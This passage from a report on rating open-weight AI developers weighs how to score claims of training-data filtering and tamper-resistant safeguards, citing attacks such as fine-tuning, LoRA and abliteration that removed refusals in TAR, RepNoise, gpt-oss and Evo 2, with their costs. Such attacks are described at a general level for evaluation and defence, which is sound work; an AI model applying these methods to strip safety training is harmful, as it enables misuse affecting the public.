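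Kuo and colleagues ran all of these tests of ART themselves. Until someone else publishes an attack on it, a rater should treat ART as a promising method that only its inventors have tested, which is how TAR deserved to be treated in 2024. The results also vary considerably with the set-up. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83 per cent of the time in the ART experiments, but only 26 per cent of the time in earlier experiments on the same type of Llama model with the same set of requests.

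### Why inventors' own tests overstate durability

People who design a defence naturally test it against the attacks they had in mind, and a long list of attacks can contain little variety. Of the 28 attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and both largely broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this result, but their main table averaged all 28 attacks, so the two that worked best counted for only one-fourteenth of the score. That average is a poor guide to the risk from real attackers, because they will look for a method that works rather than pick one at random from the list.

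The inventors of a defence also have less reason to improve the attacks than the defence. A research team may spend months adjusting its training method and then copy its attack settings from an earlier paper. If an attack fails, the team can't tell whether the defence is strong or the settings were bad, and it is easier to believe that the defence is strong. TamperBench partly compensates for this by running 40 trials per attack.

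The RepNoise and TAR papers used a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) that included only fine-tuning. This was a legitimate choice that kept the research manageable, but a reader who sees "tamper-resistant" may assume that the model also withstands abliteration. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing against harmful fine-tuning alone gives an incomplete picture, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

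The choice of measurement can also hide failures. Most studies test the model before and after the attack. *TamperTest* instead tracks the model throughout fine-tuning, because two models that end up equally harmful may have resisted for very different lengths of time. A single measurement at the end can also miss a point during fine-tuning when the model was both harmful and still capable.

Outside testers have their own biases, since they set out to find failures and a paper that breaks a well-known defence is easier to publish than one that doesn't. They may also train a weaker version of the defence than its inventors would. Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers, and their CTRL model did badly on MMLU-Pro partly because of the training data or settings, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage. The most convincing results are therefore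 those for the models the inventors released, and the safeguards in those models also failed.

### The case for raising an attacker's costs

Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi and colleagues, who broke RepNoise and TAR, partly agree. They accept that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and compare the methods to household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find the rating useful because it specifies the tools and the time, though nobody takes it as a promise that the safe will never open.

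Some results support this view. In TamperBench, CRL barely affected malicious attacks but lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which would help people who weaken a model by accident. Hossain and colleagues also tested Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. Once tuned for this attack, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But the tuned defences left every model at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength attack.

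How much a safeguard helps depends on how expensive it makes an attack. If it makes an attack fail four times out of five, the attacker needs five attempts on average, which is a serious obstacle when each attempt costs $100,000 but a trivial one when each costs $10. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that nobody knows how the number of steps needed to break each safeguard will change as models grow. The current defences could be more valuable on very large models, but there is little evidence either way.

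Open-weight models also differ from safes in that a person who removes one model's safeguards can upload the altered copy for everyone else, whereas opening one safe does not open the others. The relevant measure is therefore the effort and expense required of the first skilled person who removes the safeguards and shares the result. Increasing them may delay misuse and will stop some people who work alone, but it gives little protection once an altered copy is online.

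### What these failures mean for data filtering

These results don't show that data filtering fails, because most of the safeguards in this research suppress a behaviour or hide knowledge that the weights still contain. Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models would keep refusing. They explicitly excluded models that had never learned the dangerous material, since an attacker would first have to teach it to them.

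A rater should score claims about data filtering separately from claims about tamper resistance. If a developer says that it filtered virology out of the training data and also trained the model to keep refusing, a successful abliteration attack counts against the claim about refusals but not the one about filtering.

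## Giving credit for the stated practice

Under the simplest scoring rule, a developer earns the points for data filtering or tamper-resistant training by stating in a public document that it carried out the practice. The rater checks that the statement exists and concerns the model under review, but not whether it is true.

The AI Safety Index comes close to this rule because it relies mainly on company documents. Its entries on open-weight models show that even a simple rule is hard to apply consistently.

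### The AI Safety Index's fine-tuning indicator

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June. One of its 37 indicators, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", covers whether companies stop people from removing a model's safety measures by fine-tuning it. The Institute distinguishes between offering fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where its safety filters stay active, and releasing the weights, which may let users disable every protection "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place".

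Staff at the Future of Life Institute write a short entry on each company, and a panel of outside experts uses these entries when grading. In the previous edition, from December 2025, staff wrote "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for seven of the eight companies, all except Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. In July 2026 the phrase no longer appeared in the entries for OpenAI and Google.

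| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Source cited in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "No tamper-resistant safeguards" (gpt-oss) | Phrase absent (gpt-oss) | OpenAI's page on its open models |
| Google | Same phrase (Gemma 3) | Phrase absent (Gemma 4) | Google's Gemma 4 page |
| Meta | Same phrase (Llama 4 Maverick) | Same phrase (Llama 4 Maverick) | Llama download page |
| xAI | Same phrase (Grok 1) | Same phrase (Grok 1) | xAI's announcement of the release |
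| DeepSeek | Same phrase (R1) | Same phrase (V4) | Hugging Face page for R1 |
| Z.ai | Same phrase (GLM-4.6) | Same phrase (GLM-5) | Hugging Face page for GLM-4.6 |
| Alibaba | Same phrase (Qwen3) | Same phrase (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6) | Hugging Face collection for Qwen3 |
| Mistral | Not in the Index | Same phrase (Large 3) | Google search for "mistral large 3" |

The new entries for OpenAI and Google give no reason for the change. OpenAI's still covers gpt-oss and adds the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which "support custom safety policies". Those models classify text by rules the user writes, so they don't make gpt-oss itself harder to tamper with. Google's entry covers a newer model, but Google made no claim about tamper resistance in the Gemma 4 report. Under the stated-practice rule, both companies would have scored zero for tamper resistance in both editions. A panellist who read only the July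 entries could easily have thought that OpenAI and Google were doing better than the six companies that still had the phrase.

The sources also provide little support for the phrase. In December they were mostly download pages and code repositories, as the links on the Future of Life Institute's separate sheet for the indicator show. Such pages can establish that the weights are public, but not that the developer never trained the model to resist tampering. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the July links lead to pages for older models than the ones in the entry. The Mistral link is labeled "Hugging Face" but opens a Google search. The conclusion may well be right, but it would have been more accurate to write "no claim found" and list the documents consulted.

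In another part of the same indicator, the Institute interprets silence in the company's favor. If a company has published nothing about fine-tuning or releasing the weights of its frontier models, the Institute assumes that the public has no access to either. Both this assumption and the one about tamper resistance, which counts against the company, may usually be correct, but a rater who copies the indicator should know that they work in opposite directions.

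The indicator does not cover data filtering, so a company that had removed virology from its corpus would get the same entry as one that had kept it. OpenAI's entry omits its claim to have filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, even though filtering held up much better under O'Brien and colleagues' attacks than safeguards added later.

### Evidence and weights in the Index

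The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also says that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice, because companies choose what to disclose. It therefore picks indicators for which public evidence exists. For example, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models rather than how much they spend on protecting their weights from theft, which they rarely disclose.

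Some of the evidence comes from a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned for the July edition. The Institute marks survey answers in the entries, so readers can see which evidence came directly from the company. But the July entry on Alibaba's safety incidents cites survey answers about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model. The Institute lists Alibaba among the companies that did not respond, so either the list or the label must be wrong.

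Nobody outside the panel can work out how much the fine-tuning entry affected a company's grade. The entry is one of nine indicators in the "Current Harms" domain. Each reviewer gives the company a single letter grade for the domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains. OpenAI's grade for Current Harms rose from C- to C between the two editions, but two of the nine indicators were new and the panel had changed, so we can't tell from the rise whether the missing phrase helped.

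If every indicator counted equally, this one would make up 1/9 of a domain and 1/54 of the overall score. Moving from the lowest possible grade to the highest, which is worth 4.3 points, would add

4.3 / 54 ≈ 0.08 points

to a company's total. That is small, but Z.ai scored 0.88 in July and Alibaba 0.87, so it could have reversed their order. A rater who awards points under the stated-practice rule has to fix the weight beforehand, which at least lets companies and readers see what a sentence in a model card is worth.

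The Institute does grade evidence by strength in another indicator, on military use. It notes there that company announcements and official contracts are direct evidence for some of the facts, while other claims rest on contested or unverified reporting that the companies dispute. This ordering makes sense for military contracts. If OpenAI announces a contract with the Pentagon, the Pentagon can contradict it, and many readers will think worse of OpenAI for signing. But when a developer claims to have filtered virology out of its training data, no second party can deny the claim, and it makes the developer look good. A rater who adapts this ordering for data filtering should therefore not rank company announcements highest.

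### SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they manage severe risks. It used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion that its framework did not mention, and 100 per cent if it had implemented the relevant measures in an exemplary way. A bare mention could therefore earn some credit, but a company had to describe good measures to score well. SaferAI has since extended the ratings to twelve developers and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Because the evidence is still the company's own framework, a company could score well by describing in detail a measure that nobody carried out.

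The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates how much companies disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team defined 100 indicators for the first edition in 2023, collected public information on ten companies, scored it, and let the companies contest their scores before publication. For the second edition, in 2024, companies disclosed new information in reports they prepared themselves. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this information made up roughly half of their points.

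Those points show that a rating can lead companies to publish more, but not that the three companies' models became any safer, since a company can double its score by describing what it was already doing. Such a gain is a success for a transparency index, but in a safety index it would mislead readers into thinking the models had become harder to misuse.

A rater can avoid this by scoring disclosure and safety separately. A developer that says it filtered its data then earns disclosure points, but it earns safety points only for evidence about the model. The Future of Life Institute already has a suitable domain for disclosure, called "Information Sharing". But it puts the fine-tuning indicator in Current Harms, which it says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". By that description, a developer's statement in a model card should earn no points in Current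 Harms.

Under the user privacy indicator, also in Current Harms, the Institute considers whether people can run a company's best models on their own machines, because their conversations then stay private. Releasing the weights therefore helps a company on privacy and hurts it on fine-tuning. Separate scores for privacy and fine-tuning would show readers this trade-off, which a single domain grade hides.

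### Reasons to credit statements

The rule is attractive mainly because it takes few resources to apply. A rater needs only the developer's documents and perhaps an hour per model. Testing the claim on the weights requires computing power, suitable questions and someone who can interpret the results, and some of the test material is hazardous. A small organisation that covers dozens of models twice a year may have no realistic alternative to the rule.

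Scorers can also apply the rule consistently, but only if a written definition says what counts. Two people who read the same model card should agree on whether it mentions filtering, whereas two experts may disagree about whether an attack was strong enough. But relying on documents doesn't guarantee consistency, since the Index's entries on OpenAI and Google changed without any relevant new claim.

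Another argument is that the points give developers a reason to publish, which the experience of the Transparency Index supports. Published claims are useful even before anyone has checked them. Outsiders can't design a good test of a virology filter if they don't know the developer says it has one, and employees who know a claim is false need a public statement to contradict.

Giving credit for stated practice also helps small developers. A university group or a start-up may filter its data carefully but be unable to pay an outside team to attack the model. Independent researchers may prefer to study models with millions of users. If only tested claims earned points, such a developer might score zero for years for reasons unrelated to its work.

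Most developers' statements are probably also literally true. A company that lies about its training data has to rely on everyone who worked on it to keep quiet. A vague statement is much less risky, because almost any filter would make it true. The claims recorded so far suggest that vagueness is a more common problem than lying.

### Reasons to withhold credit

The obvious objection is that a statement is easy to make. A developer that spent months building a filter and one that only filtered its data with a short list of banned words can make the same statement and earn the same points, so the rule gives neither a reason to do more. Over time, a developer that cares mainly about its ranking will do the least that makes the statement true, or make the statement without doing even that.

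Outsiders also can't prove most practice claims false, because a failed filter can look the same as no filter. Unless a document leaks or an employee speaks out, a false claim can keep earning points indefinitely. The rater can't learn from experience either, because nobody finds out afterwards which credited claims were true.

The Future of Life Institute itself concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", after comparing what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public with their companies' conduct and positions on legislation. This finding counts less against filtering claims, because a company can break a commitment when circumstances change, whereas a filtering claim describes something the company either did or did not do. But it does suggest that a reassuring tone is poor evidence of what a company has done.

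Crediting statements also favours developers who write a lot. *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier review of company policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Amazon 58 per cent. The reviewers called Amazon's response quite short and less detailed than the others, and took off points because Amazon did not mention risk management in its safety policy or model cards. They praised the section on the physical security of its data centres. Amazon may have managed its risks badly or only written less about them, and a rater can't tell which from documents alone. The reviewers described their work as a rapid review and invited criticism, and a rater with limited time will face the same problem.

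Small developers can write a true sentence about their practices as easily as large companies can, but large companies have staff who know what raters look for and can add a sentence for each indicator. This weakens the argument that giving credit for stated practices is fair to small developers. The developer most likely to lose points is one that did the work but didn't think to mention it.

### Evidence from environmental ratings

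Companies have published voluntary reports on their environmental records for decades, and raters have used those reports to judge the companies. Researchers can compare the reports with separate pollution data, so environmental reporting is a useful test of what happens when raters give companies credit for their statements.

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) scored the disclosures of American companies in heavily polluting industries. Their index gave most of its weight to specific facts, such as measured emissions, that a poor performer would find hard to imitate. Companies with better environmental performance scored higher, so disclosure was informative in this case.

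In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Cho, Guidry and colleagues (2012) studied American companies in environmentally sensitive industries. Those with worse environmental performance tended to have better environmental reputations and were more likely to belong to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. They also tended to disclose more, and the disclosure seemed to protect their reputations. Cho and colleagues concluded that membership of the index depended more on what companies said than on what they did.

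The two studies used different samples and measures, so they don't directly compare the two kinds of disclosure. Together they suggest that a rater learns something from facts that are hard to fake, and can be badly misled by how much a company writes. A statement that a developer "filtered harmful content" is more like a general expression of environmental concern than an emissions figure.

The comparison has limits. US law requires many factories to report their toxic releases, and without that data neither group could have checked companies' claims against their conduct. No equivalent register exists for training data, so nobody can calculate how often filtering claims are true. The environmental studies also found correlations across many companies, while an AI rater may be comparing fewer than ten. But anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and outsiders have no such access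 to a factory. Misleading claims about the finished model should therefore be easier to expose than misleading claims about pollution, even if claims about its training data are not.

### Signed statements and legal liability

A rater could require a named executive to sign the claim. The executive would then have to ask the engineers whether it was true, which might catch careless errors, such as a heading that promises more than its section describes. But a signature has little force by itself. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American executives must certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones, and auditors also examine the accounts. An executive who signed a filtering claim for a rater would not face an audit or prosecution.

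Legal liability would be stronger, and regulators have already punished false statements about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of falsely describing their use of AI. Unlike a rater, the Commission can demand internal records.

California's SB 53 goes further for AI developers. Since January 2026, it has forbidden developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a claim about a smaller open-weight model may fall outside it. Enforcing the law against a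 developer in China could also be difficult.

Whether a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a developer wants only the rating points and would not otherwise filter its data. Filtering is cheaper than lying about it only if

*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of filtering, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes a false claim, and *L* is the resulting loss. At $4 per processor-hour, O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run would have cost about $11,500 for roughly 500 billion tokens. At the same rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost about $350,000 in computing. With a penalty of $1 million, the chance of exposure would have to be above 35 per cent for the threat to work. Damage to the company's reputation would raise *L*, but the cost of engineers and of useful text lost to the filter would raise *c*. Since outsiders can rarely show that a filter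 never ran, 35 per cent looks far too high.

Liability can also make disclosures worse, because a lawyer worried about false statements will usually recommend a vaguer sentence or none. "We filtered harmful content" is hard to prosecute because it is hard to prove wrong. If a rater gives it full credit, the developer loses no points by following the lawyer's advice.

### Requiring specifics

The most practical change is to give no credit until the developer supplies some details. The table applies three versions of this rule to the claims recorded earlier, assuming filtering is worth five points. In the strictest version, the developer must name the subject and training stage, describe the filter's method, and report the share of data it removed and some measurement of what it missed.

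| Model | Any statement about filtering for safety | Names the dangerous subject and training stage | Also gives method, share removed and misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loosest version gives Beam, whose developers describe removing sexual content and personal data, the same score as models with a documented biology filter. Naming the subject to be filtered is enough to correct this. The strictest version gives points only to a research group, which may be fair but would not show readers how commercial developers differ. A rater could start with the middle version and announce that the strictest will apply from a later edition, giving companies time to collect the figures.

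An honest developer can easily give specifics, because anyone who ran a filter should know what it targeted and how much it removed. Some companies will object that the details would help attackers or competitors. That concern is reasonable for a full keyword list, but much weaker for the percentage of data removed or a statement that the filter targeted virology.

A rater who can insist on only one detail should ask which subject the developer filtered out, even though the share of data removed looks more precise. A dishonest developer can invent a percentage as easily as a written claim, but a false claim about a named subject is harder to get away with because outsiders can question the model about that subject and compare its answers with those of similar models.

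## Requiring independent attack results

A stricter rater gives no points for durability until outsiders have attacked the released model and published a result showing that the safeguard held. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models earned full marks under even the strictest version of the stated-practice rule, but their original paper would earn no points for durability here because the people who built the models also ran the attacks.

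Before looking at any results, the rater has to decide how large an attack a safeguard must withstand and how much harmful ability may return before it counts as broken. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated attackers. This is a reason to set the bar well above what a hobbyist would spend. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood an attack that cost about $42, so they would not have met a bar of $1,000 of computing even if outsiders had run the test.

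### What a qualifying test must state

| Item | What the published result must include |
|---|---|
| Testers and funders | Who ran the test, who paid, and what the developer supplied |
| Model version | The exact public release and size |
| Kinds of attack | Each method tried, such as fine-tuning or abliteration |
| Tuning effort | How many settings the testers tried, and how many times they repeated each attack |
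| Budget | Steps, tokens and money, for the best run and for the whole search |
| Capability kept | General ability before and after the attack |
| Domain | The subject tested, and whether the developer had named it |

Tuning can greatly increase the cost of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues used an attack of 305 million tokens. On the earlier assumptions about H100 processors, running an attack of that length once on a model of 100 billion parameters costs about $600. If the testers try 40 combinations of settings, as TamperBench did, the cost rises to about $24,000. The first attacker may have to pay for the whole search, but anyone who learns the best settings pays for only one run, so the rater needs both figures.

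The rater also needs an ordinary model's score for general ability, because defences such as TAR caused much of their reduction in that ability before any attack.

A result in one domain is weak evidence about another. Casper and colleagues conclude that, even within science, filtering can produce a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field, but not when it removes a niche topic. If a developer claims to have removed virology data, a test on insults or hacking does not check that claim.

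Scale AI's researchers ran a test that comes close to meeting these requirements. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a small set of related viruses, and it improved on the excluded type within 50 steps. This took less than an hour on one H100, or under $4 at the price assumed earlier. They tested a released model in the domain its developers had filtered, and they stated their budget. Without an unfiltered twin, nobody can tell what share of the missing ability came back, but the result is enough to deny the developers points for durability.

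### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

Let *C*(*a*) be the lowest cost at which attack *a* breaks the safeguard. An attacker will look for the cheapest method, so the rater wants to know

*C*\* = the minimum of *C*(*a*) over all possible attacks

If testers try several attacks up to a budget *B* and all of them fail, they have shown that *C*(*a*) is greater than *B* for those attacks. This is a lower bound on the effort needed only by an attacker who uses the same methods in the same way. An untried attack may succeed on a budget much smaller than *B*, as the later attacks on TAR showed.

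A successful attack is much better evidence. If one works at cost *b*, then *C*\* is at most *b*, and no later experiment can raise that bound.

Testers can also miss a working attack by chance. If an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it fails in all 20 runs, the rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A rater should therefore prefer a test that repeats a few strong attacks many times to one that tries many attacks once each.

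### How independent the testers are

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-run | The developer designs, runs and reports the attack | TAR's 28 attacks, run by its inventors |
| Self-run with outside review | The developer runs the attack, and outsiders comment on it or test the attacked model | OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss |
| Fully independent | Outsiders choose the attack, run it and decide what to publish | Scale AI's attack on Evo 2 |

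Only third-level tests can earn durability points under this rule. A test the developer paid for can still qualify if the testers control the design and can publish unfavorable results. If the developer can stop publication, the test belongs at the second level at best.

A competitor would also count as independent, since the developer neither employs nor directs it. But competitors have a reason to publicise weaknesses in a rival's model, so the published result should name who ran the test and who paid for it. The rater can then check a competitor's result more carefully, ideally by having someone else repeat it.

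An independent attack isn't necessarily a strong one. A developer may have better training software, more computing power and more biological data than any university group, so its own attack may be the strongest the model ever faces. But a developer hoping to release a model gains nothing by finding the attack that breaks it.

Developers have no such incentive to report failures. A company hurts itself by admitting that its own attack removed its safeguards, so the rater can record the failure without waiting for outsiders to confirm it.

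### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, which means training the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous subject, and applied it to biology and cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues considered a hypothetical attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is the hypothetical attacker's, so a rater should not record it as what OpenAI spent.

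They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In the biology attack, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it biology tasks from public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they created extra training material for that skill. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

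OpenAI compared the attacked model with its closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the attacked model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It generally beat the open-weight models but did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the three open-weight models, so the study underestimates what an attacker could get from them.

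Cybersecurity training made little difference. The attacked model scored below o3 on every test, and no model succeeded in simulated company networks without hints. Most of the attacked model's mistakes came from general weaknesses that the extra training did not fix, such as giving up on a promising approach too soon.

SecureBio, an outside non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the attacked model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues also thank SecureBio, Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for feedback. They don't report what these reviewers advised, whether OpenAI followed the advice, or whether the reviewers thought the attack was strong enough.

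The study measures how dangerous gpt-oss could become, not how well its data filter holds. Wallace and colleagues did not put back the documents the filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable. Because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a model whose biology datasets had not been cut, they suggest, but did not test, that further training on biology might not bring an attacker quick gains.

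The browser makes the filter's contribution even harder to measure. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. A model that can search the web can look up facts that filtering removed from its training data, so a higher score doesn't show that its weights now contain those facts.

A rater can record from the study that the refusals failed, by OpenAI's own account, and that the filter's durability remains untested. The comparison with o3 should not earn points for durability.

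The comparison with existing models also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer shows only that its model adds a little to what is already available, a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one looking like a large step. A rater should therefore record the attacked model's capability as well as its lead over existing models.

### RAND's study and other outside tests

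RAND, an American research organisation, has tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says in an interview on RAND's website that the models were nearly as capable as frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could remove them.

This is independent evidence from the right domain, and it should make a rater sceptical of any developer that claims its model's refusals would survive an attack. But Guerra doesn't name the models, describe the attack or give its cost in the interview, so a rater would need those details from the study itself before counting the evidence against any particular developer.

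Guerra also warns against reading too much into such results. Information is one early step towards a biological attack, and someone would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Testing the whole path is very difficult, so researchers rely on tests of particular steps. A durability score measures how easily someone can remove a safeguard, but the harm that might follow depends on many other factors.

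*Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, gives a more specific price, citing research in which fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for less than $200, reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1 per cent. The article also reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorists' use of technology. The test included two models whose safety training had already been removed, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of harmful requests. Tests like this provide only half of the information the form requires, because they show how a model behaves without its safety training but not how much work it took to remove that training.

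Government institutes have better access to hazardous test material than most researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot AI offers as a service. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

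The institutes tested Kimi K3's capabilities and refusals with its safety training intact. Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July 2026, and *Guardrails Under Test* says nobody outside the company knows how well the safeguards withstand attempts to remove them. The model seems to have few safeguards against helping with hacking.

AISI's other cyber tests in July 2026 also measured capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) covers tampering, but only in protein models.

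SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is another outside test that did not measure durability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Testing whether tampering removes GLM-5.2's refusals on those tasks would be pointless, because it did not refuse any of them.

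### Models that nobody attacks

Researchers prefer to attack popular models, so under this rule large developers will accumulate failures while small ones have no results. Even large developers will probably have few usable results. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers and others had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of its proposed practices, and most met none. Those practices differ from the requirements for a qualifying test here, but a rater who applies this rule today should expect a column of mostly zeros.

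A shared testing fund would reduce the imbalance. Developers, philanthropists or governments could pay into it, and its managers would choose both the models and the testers, so that developers couldn't pick friendly testers. The managers might test the most downloaded models every year and a few others at random, so that small developers also have some chance of being tested. The computing is affordable, as the $24,000 estimate above suggests. Most of the money would probably go to people who can design the attacks and judge the answers.

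RAND's *Canary* is a partial precedent. RAND runs the project with METR to evaluate frontier models before release and share the results with other researchers. RAND discloses on the project's page that its main funding comes from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED. Raters would need a similar arrangement for models already released, and the tests would have to include tampering.

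*Guardrails Under Test* argues that testing should happen before release, when a developer can still decide to keep the weights private. It estimates that a competent team could determine within a few weeks whether a frontier open-weight model's guardrails can be removed. A rater can encourage such tests by counting them toward the score if the testers can publish their results and someone confirms that the developer released the same weights they tested. A test on an earlier checkpoint would need repeating.

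### Dangerous data and published methods

Testing a filter properly means trying to teach the model what the filter removed. For weapons-related biology, this requires material that few universities want to store and no careful developer will hand out. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their own training data took more expertise than a novice would have.

A government institute or another vetted organisation could hold the hazardous material and run attacks for outsiders, who could design the attacks but would receive only the scores. Alternatively, a developer could filter an obscure but safe topic in the same way and let anyone try to restore the model's knowledge of it. This would test the method without spreading hazardous text, but success on a safe topic might not carry over to virology, and the developer would have to plan the test before pretraining.

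Publishing an attack can also help people who want to use it. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the attacked model private, judging that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. A rater can accept the same restraint from outside testers. They need to publish the kind of attack, the budget and the outcome, but they can share the training data and exact settings confidentially with a second team that checks the result.

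Keeping a method secret prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in it. Secrecy has little benefit for abliteration, since anyone can already download the tools. It is easier to justify for a new attack, or for a carefully assembled biology dataset that would save an attacker months of work.

### Retest dates and the "not tested" mark

The weights of a released model stay the same while attacks get better and cheaper, so passing a tamper-resistance test becomes less informative every year. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that data filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them, and that AI agents can help people remove safeguards. Similarly, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an agent can do the engineering, someone who could never have fine-tuned a model alone needs only to pay for the computing.

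Having passes expire after one year would be a reasonable starting point for an index published once or twice a year. The rater should ask for an earlier retest when someone breaks the same kind of safeguard in another model. Failures need not expire, because the attack will keep working on that version.

The rater then needs more than two marks:

| Mark | When the rater uses it | Durability points |
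|---|---|---|
| Withstood | A qualifying test from the past year found that the safeguard held | Full |
| Failed | An attack within the budget broke the safeguard | None |
| Not tested | Nobody has published a qualifying test | None |
| Test expired | The last pass is more than a year old | None until someone repeats the test |
| No safeguard | The model complied without any tampering | None |

Four of these marks earn the same number of points but mean different things. "Failed" means that someone knows how to remove the safeguard, while "not tested" means that nobody has published an adequate attempt to do so.

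Leaving durability out of an untested model's score would give developers a reason to discourage testing, for instance through licence terms. Suppose that an index has ten points, five of them for durability, and that two developers each earn four of the other five. The developer whose model failed a durability test would get 40 per cent, while the developer whose model was untested would get 80 per cent.

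Giving the untested developer zero avoids that reward, but the total still makes it look as bad as the one that failed. To show the difference, the rater can print the range of possible scores next to the total. The untested developer would be listed at 4 points, with a possible 9 if its safeguard withstood a test, and the other at 4 with no range.

Developers should also have a right of reply. The rater could send each result to the developer two weeks before publication and ask for factual corrections. This would catch errors such as testing the wrong release or using a question format that the model handles badly. The second error made TAR appear to have lost its biology knowledge. The rater should publish the developer's reply beside the result, and the tester should decide whether to repeat the attack. The developer should not be able to delay publication or remove a failure.

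If the developer fixes the weakness in a new release, the new version starts as "not tested". The old version is still scored as a failure, because people who downloaded it can keep using it.

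## Discounting claims in proportion to their evidence

A rater who credits stated practices may give full points to a developer who did nothing, and a rater who waits for independent attack results gives zero to almost everyone. Under the third rule, a developer earns part of the points:

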